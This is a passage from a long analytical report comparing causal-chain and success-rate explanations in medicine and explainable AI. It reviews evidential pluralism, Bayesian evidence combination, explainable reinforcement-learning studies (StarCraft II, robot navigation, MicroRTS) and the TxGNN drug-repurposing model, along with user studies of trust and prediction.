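Evidential pluralism did not support the heart-rhythm drugs. Before 1989, doctors had a mechanism and knew that the drugs were correlated with fewer extra heartbeats, but nobody had established that they were correlated with longer life. Howick nevertheless thinks that evidential pluralism would have made matters worse in practice, because manufacturers could have used its emphasis on mechanisms to win approval on a surrogate endpoint. The more recent case of aducanumab lends his worry some support. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the drug accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence that critics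 considered weak, and the drug was later abandoned.

The deaths in the trial pose a harder problem for the thesis, because the investigators concluded that doctors should not give encainide or flecainide to such patients although they did not know how the drugs killed. Pluralists distinguish knowing that some mechanism exists from knowing its steps, so they can still say that the investigators had established the cause of the deaths. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) accepts that a clinical study can provide evidence that a mechanism exists without revealing its details. A large randomised trial leaves few other explanations for a difference in deaths. This answer saves the thesis but makes it less demanding, since after a good enough trial a doctor may not need to know the causal chain. Separate evidence for the mechanism matters more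 when the figures come from ordinary hospital records, where doctors chose who received the treatment.

Jones and colleagues wrote their paper to answer the charge that evidential pluralism invites bias. They argue that "mechanistic study" covers a range of designs rather than a single weak one, including laboratory experiments, simulations and even randomised trials that measure an intermediate step, and that reviewers can check each for bias. They add that mechanistic and comparative studies tend to go wrong for different reasons, so a shared error is less likely to explain their agreement.

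Their main example is a review of laws requiring face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Comparisons between places linked the laws to fewer infections, but places with such laws could have differed in other ways. The reviewers therefore looked separately at surveys and observational data on whether the laws made more people wear masks, and at other studies on whether masks reduced transmission. They concluded that the laws worked.

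The example shows how the method works but does little to show that it is reliable. Two of the paper's four authors did the review as a proof of concept, without searching systematically for all the relevant studies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown, over a range of cases, that pluralist reviews reach more reliable conclusions than orthodox ones. Their argument about independent errors also assumes that reviewers see all the evidence, whereas Howick worries that a company may choose which evidence they see.

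### London's case for acting without a mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London applied the medical side of this dispute to AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being certain why it helps. But some well-explained treatments failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed it was false. London concluded that medicine already relies on opaque but tested methods and may treat AI the same way. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) write in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that, for London, accuracy should come before explanation, and demanding explanations could delay useful systems.

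London's analogy overlooks the difference between not knowing how lithium acts on a patient and not knowing how an opaque AI system reached its output. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee better outcomes. A system could have predicted almost perfectly whose extra beats flecainide would suppress, yet more patients would have died if doctors had acted on its predictions. London's proposal addresses this danger by also requiring trials that compare an AI system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.

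In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that hospitals can both test a system and explain it. They argue that medicine's tolerance of unexplained drugs does not make ignorance desirable. They concede that the usual explanations of AI models are not evidence about the effects of treatments.

Test results may also be less reliable in new settings for AI than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the objection that a model's performance can fall sharply in another hospital in the same city. An explanation of the model can sometimes reveal this risk early. In *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from the British research group CHAI, a model correctly identifies a brain scan with a tumour, but an explanation tool shows that it relied on the eyeball. Good results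 on similar scans would be a poor reason to trust that model on scans that don't show the eye.

### Carrying a result over to a different patient

A treatment's success rate also describes the patients who supplied the data, and it may not hold for others. *Preliminary report* states that nobody knew whether its results applied to other people who might receive the drugs. Howick and colleagues cite benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients in ordinary use.

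Advocates of evidence-based medicine accept that physiology has a role in applying trial results to patients unlike those in the trial. Gordon Guyatt and Paul Glasziou gave the example of a trial that excluded everyone over 60. A doctor could reasonably expect the treatment to work in a patient of 61, because the relevant processes in the body change slowly, but should be less confident about a patient of 90. Aronson and colleagues raise similar questions about patients with poor kidney function. A doctor who knows only the success rate has no reason to check the kidneys, but if they remove the drug from the body, a dose that was safe in the trial may build up in such a patient.

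Writing out a causal chain can also show what to check when the people are much alike but their circumstances differ. Howick and colleagues describe a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided extra food and taught mothers about nutrition. Severe malnutrition among children aged six months to two years fell by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. Families there often used the food to replace other meals or gave it to other family members, and husbands and mothers-in-law made many of the decisions that planners had expected mothers to make. Planners who had written out the steps from extra food to healthier children could have checked for these problems beforehand.

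Howick and colleagues doubt that knowing the mechanism can, in general, show whether a trial result applies to a new patient. They cite what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle: the doctor must know that the mechanism works in the new patient as it did in the trial, but a doctor who knew that would hardly need the trial. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism at which the new patient and the trial patients are likely to differ. This leaves less to compare, but the doctor must still guess which stages those are, and will miss a mechanism that nobody suspects, like the one that killed patients in the heart-rhythm trial.

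Mechanisms are therefore more useful for questioning whether a success rate applies than for confirming that it does. One broken step can make the rate irrelevant, as with the viral sinus infection. The doctor can be confident that the rate applies only if every important step is the same, including steps that nobody has described.

### Adding the two kinds of evidence together

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to calculate what a mechanism adds. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

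odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a small trial has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that drug A increases the chance of recovery from a sinus infection. A doctor who knows nothing about the drug's mechanism might begin with a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. The trial multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 1 and a probability of 0.5. A colleague who has already seen laboratory evidence that the drug bursts the bacteria might begin at 0.6. The same trial raises her odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 0.86, so she is fairly confident while the first doctor is still undecided.

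The laboratory evidence moved the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Together, the laboratory and trial evidence multiply the odds by 24. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the results are independent both among drugs that work and among drugs that do not, meaning that within each group the laboratory result does not make the trial result any more or less likely.

Strong enough trial results should outweigh even a persuasive mechanism. A cardiologist who was 90% sure that encainide saved lives would put the odds at 9 to 1. If the deaths in the trial were a thousand times less likely with a drug that saved lives than with one that didn't, those odds would fall to 0.009 to 1, a probability below 1%.

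Suppose the first doctor, who has reached 0.5 on the trial results alone, asks someone to explain why drug A works. A person who knows the results can nearly always think of a plausible causal chain. If the chance of finding one is 95% whether or not the drug works, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.5. A doctor who gives the new chain the same weight as the laboratory evidence will multiply the odds by 6 and arrive at 0.86, which counts the trial twice because the chain was made up to fit its results.

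A causal explanation given after the result can still be well supported. If laboratory experiments had already confirmed its steps, they count fully as evidence, even if the doctor hears of them last. A newly invented explanation can also gain support by passing a new test. For example, if drug A works by attacking bacterial cell walls, it should not help patients with viral infections, and researchers can check this in patients whose results were not used to come up with the explanation.

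Institutions can reduce double counting by judging each kind of evidence separately. Jones and colleagues describe how the International Agency for Research on Cancer assesses whether a substance causes cancer. Separate groups of experts review studies of people, animal experiments and mechanisms. Each group grades its evidence before they meet to combine the grades under a fixed scheme. An AI system that retrieves a success rate and then writes a causal chain to go with it does not separate the judgements in this way. Its message about drug A could read exactly like one based on laboratory work, unless it named the experiments behind each step.

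## Robots and game-playing agents that explain actions by causal chain or by probability of success

If a system retrieves a success rate and then writes a causal chain to match it, the chain adds no evidence beyond the rate. The system can instead take the chain from a model of how its actions change its surroundings. Researchers have built such models in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

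Many agents keep a Q-value for each action in each state. The Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less. An agent can choose well by picking the action with the highest Q-value, but the number doesn't show why the action works, and it means little to most users.

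Around 2020, one group of researchers had agents explain their actions by causal chains, and another had agents explain theirs by probability of success. Both groups tested the explanations on people, though with small agents in simple tasks.

### Causal chains for a StarCraft II agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model. The paper's main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can build supply depots or barracks, train marines, or attack.

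The model starts from a causal graph that the researchers drew by hand. Each node is a variable, such as the number of barracks, and each arrow is labelled with an action. Arrows labelled "train marines" run from supply depots and barracks to the size of the army, because depots and barracks affect army size only when the agent trains marines. Other arrows run from the army to destroyed enemy units and buildings, for which the agent earns its reward.

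The graph shows what influences what, but not by how much. For that, the model has a structural equation for each variable and each action that affects it. With linear regression, the equation for the army when the agent trains marines has this form:

army size = a + b × supply depots + c × barracks

The program estimates a, b and c during training. It stores every step the agent takes, and when the agent trains marines, it uses that step to update only the equations for training marines.

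To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. More supply depots lead to a larger army, which leads to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program keeps only the two ends to avoid overwhelming the reader.

The program answers a "why not" question by making a comparison. Suppose the agent has one supply depot and builds another, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The program uses the equations to simulate the conditions that would favour barracks, which in Madumal and colleagues' example include three depots. It then keeps only the variables that differ between the simulated and actual states, here three depots against one. The user reads that building a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and that the goal is to destroy more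 enemy units and buildings. This message is a causal chain in this report's sense, and it does not include how often building a depot at this point leads to success.

### Better predictions without more trust

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 American crowdworkers, 30 in each of four groups. One group watched clips of the game without explanations. Another read which variable an action was likely to increase, without further steps. The last two groups read causal chains, one in a plain version and the other in a version that broke actions into finer detail. Participants first watched five clips, during which they could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action.

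| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Relevant variable only | 56% |
| Detailed causal chain | 63% |
| Plain causal chain | 68% |

These percentages are calculated from the average scores, with "I don't know" counted as wrong. The plain causal chain did reliably better than both no explanation and the relevant-variable explanation, but the detailed version did not, so the extra steps brought no visible benefit.

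Participants also rated the plain causal chains higher than the relevant-variable explanations on five-point scales, by 0.87 points for completeness, 1.01 for sufficient detail and 0.74 for satisfaction. Their ratings of their own understanding were only 0.40 points higher, a difference that could be chance. Participants predicted better with the causal chains but did not reliably feel that they understood better, which is roughly the reverse of the illusion of explanatory depth.

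Trust did not differ significantly on any of the four items, which measured confidence, predictability, reliability and safety. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent may have been an untrustworthy player. If the agent did play badly, people had no reason to trust it more when explanations made its behaviour clearer. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

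Someone can predict an action without being able to judge whether it is a good one. A doctor might learn to predict that a system will recommend antibiotics after ten days of symptoms and still not know when that recommendation is wrong. Participants in this study could not accept or reject the agent's moves, so the results do not show whether causal chains led to appropriate reliance.

### Adding the action that comes next

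Madumal and colleagues then asked 30 people to write their own explanations of the agent's play. In many of the 240 explanations, people mentioned a future action that the present one would make possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which allows ice to form, and the ice causes an accident.

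The group's next model, in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds such future actions. A neural network learns from past games which later action depends most on the present one. In the earlier model's explanation, the agent trained marines to enlarge its army. The new model's explanation adds that the army is below its best size of 18 and that training marines makes an attack possible.

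The paper also corrects a weakness in the earlier explanations. The structural equations describe the game, so they show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. The new model adds a small decision tree that imitates the agent's policy. An explanation mentions a variable only if it appears both in the tree's conditions for the action and in the causal chain. This brings the explanation closer to the agent's behaviour. The tree is only an approximation, but it predicted the StarCraft II agent's next action 97% of the time.

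In one study, 90 participants each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each. In the battle and rescue scenarios, participants predicted what the agent would do. In the third, they worked with the agent to build a series of structures and chose their own next action.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Causal chain with future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
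| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaboration | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The benefit of a causal chain seems to depend on the task. The new explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, but they did reliably better than the earlier causal chains only in the collaboration. The earlier chains did little better than no explanation in the rescue and the collaboration. In the battle, their advantage over no explanation was significant on one statistical test and just short of significance on another (p = 0.056).

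The researchers do not know why the collaboration benefited so much. One plausible reason is that a helper needs to know what the agent is preparing to do, and the new explanations include this information. Similarly, a nurse who learns that a doctor ordered a blood test to decide whether to operate knows what to prepare. Choosing how to help an agent is closer to a real decision than predicting its moves, but participants did not have to reject bad advice, and the study did not measure trust.

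### Three ways to compute a probability of success

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) explains a robot's actions by probability of success rather than by causal chain. A robot would justify going left with a statement such as "73.6% probability of reaching the goal" instead of a Q-value of −0.181. The paper proposes three ways of computing the percentage.

The memory-based method counts past attempts. For each action in each state, the program records how many times the robot took the action and how many of those occasions belonged to an attempt that reached the goal:

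probability of success = occasions in successful attempts / all occasions

If a robot has gone through the right-hand door 20 times, and 14 of those times were in successful attempts, the probability of success is 14/20, or 70%. This is a success rate as defined earlier. The drawback of counting this way is that the program has to store every step of each attempt, and counting becomes impractical when the robot sees camera images that hardly ever repeat exactly.

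The learning-based method stores one running estimate, P, for each action in each state. After every step, the program moves the estimate towards the value for the next step:

new P = old P + α × (success flag + next P − old P)

The success flag is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. If α is 0.3, the old estimate is 0.50 and the next estimate is 0.80, a step that doesn't complete the task changes the estimate to 0.50 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.80 − 0.50) = 0.59. An action that often leads to situations with high estimates therefore gradually gets a high estimate too.

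The third method, which Cruz and colleagues call introspection-based, needs no extra storage because it converts the Q-value directly. If the only reward, R, comes at the goal, then an agent n steps away has a Q-value of roughly R × γⁿ, so the Q-value indicates the distance to the goal. The program turns this into a percentage with a logarithm:

probability of success ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1

The formula sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. (The full version also multiplies by a factor that allows for random errors in movement.) For a Q-value of 0.621 and a reward of 1, the logarithm is −0.207 and the result is 0.897, or 89.7%.

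This last figure comes from a formula whose logarithm and constants Cruz and colleagues chose so that the curve would resemble those from the other two methods. It is not a frequency, though a user would take it for a success rate. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always reaches its goal but needs ten more steps has a Q-value of about 0.35, and the formula gives 77% instead of 100%. If one last action earns the reward half the time and nothing otherwise, its Q-value is 0.5, and the formula gives 85% instead of 50%.

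In a simple navigation task, the formula came fairly close to the counted frequencies. The mean squared errors that Cruz and colleagues report imply a typical gap of 8 to 10 percentage points during training. They then applied the formula to a robot arm that sorts objects by sight, and obtained 59% for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. They had no counted frequencies for that task, so nobody knows how accurate those percentages were.

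Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, found a further problem when they extended the formula to a simulated drone searching for a mailbox. Some of the drone's Q-values were negative, so the formula could not take their logarithms. The researchers rescaled the Q-values so that the highest one observed was close to the maximum reward, which the formula converts to a probability of nearly 100%. As they point out, a drone that has failed to learn its task can still display high probabilities of success. These figures could encourage people to over-rely on the drone even though it performs poorly.

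### Why the probability is not the effect of the action

Even a correctly counted success rate for a robot's action depends on what the robot does afterwards. In the navigation task, for example, the robot starts in a room with a door on each side, and two mirror-image routes lead to a room with a table. Each room along the way has an exit that ends the attempt in failure.

| Action in the starting room | Success rate after 50 attempts |
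|---|---|
| Take the right-hand door | 70% |
| Stay in the room | 64% |
| Take the left-hand door | 48% |

Since the routes are mirror images, neither door is better. The left-hand door scored lower because the robot had practised that route less and more often took a wrong exit further on. When Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with random errors in the robot's movement, the robot happened to explore the left-hand route first, and the ranking reversed, with 69% for the left-hand door and 51% for the right. By 300 attempts the robot had learned both routes, and the figures for all three actions had converged.

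Staying put brings the robot no closer to the table, so its 64% success rate comes entirely from what the robot did later. Compared with staying put, the right-hand door has a success rate only 6 percentage points higher, at 70%. Once the robot has learned its task, a pointless pause can have almost the same success rate as a useful step, because the robot reaches the table anyway.

The difference of 6 points may be misleading. The memory-based method still counts attempts from early training, when the robot failed often. If the robot used one door mainly in its early attempts and the other mainly later, the later door will look better because the robot had become more skilful. A similar problem would arise with drug A if doctors had given it mostly to patients with mild infections.

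The robot therefore reports the probability of success if it takes this action now and then behaves as usual. That probability can help someone decide whether to let the robot continue, but it does not show how much the action contributes, or what would happen if a person took over after the next step. Medical success rates have the same limitation, since patients who take drug A may also receive other care that affects their recovery.

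### What users thought of the percentages

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful explanations of a robot's actions were. Each participant saw eight actions, each explained with either a probability of success or a Q-value, chosen at random. The researchers recruited 228 people and analysed responses from 183, after excluding those who finished in under five minutes.

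The 84 participants who knew least about machine learning rated the Q-value explanations 1.94 on average and the probability explanations 7.56. The 22 who considered themselves experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. The reported significance tests compare each set of ratings with the midpoint of 5, not with each other. This matters little for the non-experts because the gap is so large, but the one-point gap among experts could be chance.

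Q-values mean nothing to most people, so almost any readable sentence might have done better. The experiment did not include a causal chain as an alternative or test whether the percentages helped people notice a bad action. Cruz and colleagues also say they had not yet evaluated trust.

Some explanations compared two actions. One justified moving left by giving it a 95.8% probability of reaching the table, against 89.7% for moving right. Such comparisons supply some of the information missing from a single success rate, and non-experts rated them slightly higher than single percentages (7.88 against 7.25). But the two routes were the same mirror images as before, so the six-point advantage reflected the robot's training and not a difference between the doors. The 95.8% figure also does not follow from the logarithmic formula, which gives 93.6% for the Q-value that other participants saw.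 Participants could not have noticed either problem, and their ratings of usefulness do not measure whether a percentage was accurate.

### Both ingredients for one action

The robot in the starting room can show what a combined explanation would add. The messages below use the memory-based figures after 50 attempts.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| With a causal chain | The robot took the right-hand door. This door leads to a room from which it can go on to the table. |
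| With a success rate | The robot took the right-hand door. It reached the table in 70% of past cases after doing so. |
| Combined explanation | The robot took the right-hand door. This door leads to a room from which it can go on to the table. It reached the table in 70% of past cases after doing so. |
| Combined explanation with a comparison | The robot took the right-hand door. This door leads to a room from which it can go on to the table. It reached the table in 70% of past cases after doing so, and in 64% after staying where it was. |

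Someone who knows that a cupboard now blocks the next room can tell from the causal chain that the 70% success rate no longer applies. They can learn from the success rate that the robot often goes wrong on the way, which is not in the chain. They can learn only from the last message that choosing this door now made little difference.

Neither Madumal's group nor Cruz's showed participants a message that paired a plausible causal chain with a comparison showing that the move hardly changed the chance of success. If users simply add the two parts together, as lay judges seemed to do when they rated explanations, the causal chain will make the move look better despite the comparison.

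### One model for the reasons and the probabilities

The messages in the table take their causal chain from a map of the rooms and their percentages from a separate count. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, proposes using a single causal model for both. He says an AI adviser should explain why its recommendation makes the preferred outcome more likely and what risks it carries, so the model has to link each possible action to the probabilities of its outcomes.

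Cox contrasts this with ordinary statistical explanation. In one dataset, fathers' heights account for about 7.5% of the variation in their adult children's heights. That helps predict a child's height, but it does not show what would happen if fathers were taller. If tall men tended to marry tall women and only the mother's height mattered, making fathers taller would not change their children's heights. Recommending an action requires a model of what happens when someone intervenes.

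A Bayesian network, one of the types of model he reviews, stores a table of probabilities for each link in a causal graph. Suppose that drug A helps patients only by killing bacteria, and that the network contains these invented values:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| The bacteria die within a week, with drug A | 0.90 |
| The bacteria die within a week, without drug A | 0.50 |
| The patient recovers, if the bacteria die | 0.85 |
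| The patient recovers, if the bacteria survive | 0.35 |

The probability of recovery with and without the drug then follows from the links:

with drug A: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.80

without drug A: 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.60

The same model gives the causal chain, the success rate of 80%, the comparison rate of 60% and a ΔP of 0.20, and it keeps them consistent when the facts change. If a test shows that the bacteria resist drug A, so that they die no more often with it than without it, the first probability drops to 0.50 and the predicted recovery rate to 0.60. A doctor who had only the overall success rate would have to guess how much to adjust it.

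This consistency means that the causal chain and the probability of success can no longer be used to check each other. If the model omits a harmful effect, as cardiologists' reasoning about encainide and flecainide did, both will be wrong, and their agreement will make the error more convincing. Testing the model would still require a success rate counted separately, from patients whose data did not go into it.

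Cox describes it as an intuition that people will trust a system more if it can explain itself in terms of cause and effect. The StarCraft II study did not clearly support that intuition. Cox also acknowledges that current methods cannot discover valid causal models from data both automatically and reliably.

### Learning the causal graph from play

Finding the causal graph is also the main practical obstacle for action influence models, since Madumal and colleagues had to draw theirs by hand. In 2023, Yu, Ruan and Xing published a causal world model that learns the graph from data. According to *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), this method uses statistical tests to find which variables depend on each other when the others are held fixed, then estimates how much each action contributes to each link. It can also handle continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel,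 but the tests become very slow as the number of variables grows.

Zhang and colleagues propose a faster method, CausalXRL, and demonstrate it on MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which many units act at once. Experts choose the variables, such as how many barracks or heavily armed "Heavy" units each side has. For every pair of variables, the program uses recorded games to estimate how a change in the first affects the next change in the second, with the other variables held constant. It draws an arrow from the first to the second only if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. One set of arrows summarises the agent's overall strategy, and another, with a strength for each arrow, describes a particular moment in the game.

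On a reduced version of MicroRTS, CausalXRL built its graph in half a second, while two older methods took 7 and 21 seconds. Its graphs predicted the agent's actions with 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for a decision tree. Calling the arrows in these graphs causal assumes that the chosen variables include everything relevant, and data from recorded games cannot guarantee that.

The graphs can also omit real causes. In the game, players produce Heavy units at barracks, but the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy Heavy units disappeared when Zhang and colleagues tightened the criterion for drawing arrows from a 90% interval to the 95% interval they normally use. A user who takes a missing arrow as proof of no effect will sometimes be wrong.

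Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system and each answered prediction questions with and without the causal graph, with different questions each time. Without the graph, they had SHAP feature attributions and could look back at earlier moments in the game. They answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the graph and 4 of 8 without it. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, and a difference of four answers is a small basis for any conclusion. Some questions also closely matched what the graph displayed. One asked which type of allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, and the graph had arrows leading from the enemy's Heavy units.

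The players then rated the graphs for individual moments on three statements about trust: that the agent would act as the explanations indicated, that its next moves were predictable, and that the explanations matched its strategy. The average ratings were between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5. The players did not rate SHAP on these statements, so the scores do not show that the causal graph increased trust. A player could also agree with all three statements about an agent that reliably loses. The graphs did not give the probability of winning after a move, which might have helped players recognise such an agent.

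## Drug predictions supported by biological pathways or by published trials

A strategy game has so few variables that researchers can draw its causal graph by hand. Medicine has far more, but public databases record millions of links among drugs, proteins and diseases, and a program can search them for a path from a drug to a disease. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such program, TxGNN, which predicts new uses for existing drugs and shows the biological paths behind each prediction.

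A group led by Qian Yang at Cornell University instead showed doctors published studies relevant to an AI's suggestion. TxGNN's routes resemble a causal chain, while a published trial can provide a success rate and often a comparison rate.

### How TxGNN chooses a path

TxGNN works on a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is an entity such as a drug, protein or disease, and each edge is a recorded relationship between two nodes. The graph has 123,527 nodes and about eight million edges. It covers 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug.

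The model represents every node by a list of numbers, which it adjusts repeatedly using information from neighbouring nodes. To score a drug for a disease, it multiplies their lists position by position, weights the products and adds them to get a total, s. It then converts s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If s is 2.1, p is 0.89. This is the model's confidence in the case, not the share of patients who would recover. Rare diseases have few recorded links, so the model also uses information from diseases that share genes or symptoms. For a disease with no links of its own, 90% of the list comes from similar diseases, compared with about 20% for a well-documented one.

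A separate part of the program uses a method called GraphMask to find the edges that mattered to the prediction. For each edge, a small neural network either lets information through or replaces it with a substitute value. During training, the network learns to replace the information on as many edges as possible while keeping the predictions close to the originals. Each edge receives an importance score between 0 and 1, and the display joins important edges into paths between the drug and the disease.

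Huang and colleagues tested whether the predictions depend on these edges. When the model used only the edges with scores above 0.5, about 15% of the total, its accuracy barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886, where 1 is perfect. When it used only the other 85%, accuracy fell to 0.628. The paths therefore describe the model's computation fairly well, though they may still be wrong about the drug.

### Why a path is not a demonstrated cause

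*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how an expert would explain that ibuprofen relieves pain. The drug inhibits COX, which the body needs to make prostaglandins, and prostaglandins contribute to pain. As a path in a knowledge graph, this becomes ibuprofen – COX – arachidonic acid pathway – pain. The path doesn't show that ibuprofen inhibits COX, so a drug that stimulated COX could have the same path, although a doctor would expect it to make pain worse. The edges in TxGNN's graph also have no direction, so a path does not show which thing acts on which.

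Wang and colleagues designed DrugExplorer, an interface for exploring such paths, and demonstrated it on Alzheimer's disease. The model suggested pergolide and orphenadrine, with paths linking them to proteins associated with the disease. Yet some studies had reported that patients with the disease should avoid these drugs, so a link between a drug and a disease can be a reason to withhold the drug as well as to prescribe it.

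Another path in the demonstration ran from the diabetes drug repaglinide to CYP2C8, an enzyme that helps the liver break down drugs, then to ibuprofen and a protein associated with Alzheimer's. Two drugs broken down by the same enzyme do not necessarily have the same benefits.

Some paths are closer to analogies. For a rare disorder in which the body retains too much water, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite. The path ran from the disorder to the gene AVPR2, then to heart failure, the gene NPR1 and the drug. Heart failure appears because it also involves fluid retention, but it is not a step in the treatment, since the patient need not have it. Huang and colleagues supply the causal explanation themselves, proposing that greater NPR1 activity could make the body excrete more water and so offset the fault in AVPR2. A doctor would also have to supply a causal explanation before checking whether the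 proposed treatment makes sense.

Huang and colleagues also checked TxGNN's predictions against the records of 1.27 million patients at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. They compared the odds of doctors using a drug for a particular disease with the odds of them using it for other diseases. The logarithm of this odds ratio averaged 2.26 for TxGNN's top-ranked new suggestions, compared with 1.09 on average and 2.92 for approved treatments. Doctors were therefore already prescribing many of the suggested drugs to patients with those diseases. But the figures are based on prescriptions rather than recoveries, so they are not success rates.

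Deferasirox, for example, was suggested for Wilson's disease. The drug and the disease had a very high log odds ratio of 5.26, and Huang and colleagues also support the suggestion with research indicating that deferasirox may remove iron from the liver. But Wilson's disease is an excess of copper, so neither piece of evidence shows that the drug treats it.

### Twelve experts judge the predictions

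Huang and colleagues report a pilot study with five physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. The participants saw 16 predictions, 12 of them correct. For each, they decided whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy was 79.2% with paths and 54.2% without them. The reported 46% improvement is a relative increase, equivalent to 25 percentage points.

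Wang and colleagues had already published the same figures and described the design more fully. Each participant judged four predictions in each of four conditions, for a total of 48 judgements per condition. One condition showed only the prediction and the model's case confidence. Each of the others also explained the prediction with important neighbours of the drug and the disease, a small section of the graph, or paths. The same GraphMask algorithm produced all three types of explanation.

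| Explanation | Correct judgements | Mean confidence | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 2.38 | 18 seconds |
| Neighbouring nodes | 54.2% | 2.69 | about 92 seconds |
| Section of the graph | 66.7% | 3.17 | about 92 seconds |
| Paths | 79.2% | 3.54 | 58 seconds |

Participants thought for much longer when they saw neighbouring nodes than when they saw no explanation, but they were no more accurate. Seeing how the drug and the disease were connected does seem to have helped, although the difference in accuracy between paths and sections of the graph could be due to chance.

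The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most of the predictions were correct. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 75%, only about four points less than the experts scored with paths. If each condition had the same three-to-one mix of correct and incorrect predictions, either of these patterns would produce the reported averages:

| | Without explanation | With paths |
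|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1: correct predictions accepted | 24 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Pattern 1: wrong predictions rejected | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Pattern 2: correct predictions accepted | 20 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Pattern 2: wrong predictions rejected | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Both patterns give 26 right answers without an explanation and 38 with paths. In the first, the paths only make people accept more predictions, while in the second they also help people catch errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts could identify failure points more effectively with paths, but neither paper's main text separates accuracy on correct predictions from accuracy on wrong ones. Participants also did not judge the drugs before seeing the predictions, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance from the results.

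The interviews suggest that paths might not protect people from bad advice about drugs or diseases they don't know. All twelve participants told Wang and colleagues that they relied first on their own knowledge, and nine said they still checked the explanation when that knowledge was enough to decide. When they did not know the drug or the disease, they judged whether the explanation seemed medically relevant. The explanation for a wrong prediction can easily seem relevant, since a path may look relevant without showing that the drug helps. Some participants were more critical, and one dismissed paths through a shared part of the body as "more like a correlation rather than a causation". The display could also mislead people, because a thick line marked an edge that was important to the prediction, and they could mistake it for a strong biological effect.

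Five participants wanted more biomedical detail about the nodes and edges. One said they could look up a protein's role in the literature but would prefer to see it in the tool. Participants also stressed that trials would have to confirm the predictions. A pain physician described checking the proposed mechanism and the risk of side effects, then trying a drug on patients whom standard treatments had not helped, and running a trial if it seemed to work. He considered a good path enough reason to investigate a drug, a much lower standard than the one for routine prescribing.

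### Published studies beside an AI's suggestion

Yang's group began with how doctors persuade one another, and interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians, who help doctors find research, according to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*. Earlier projects had mostly explained how an algorithm worked or what data had trained it, which Yang said was not enough. *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation* reports that the doctors were more interested in whether anyone had validated the tool in clinical trials, but nobody had done so for these tools.

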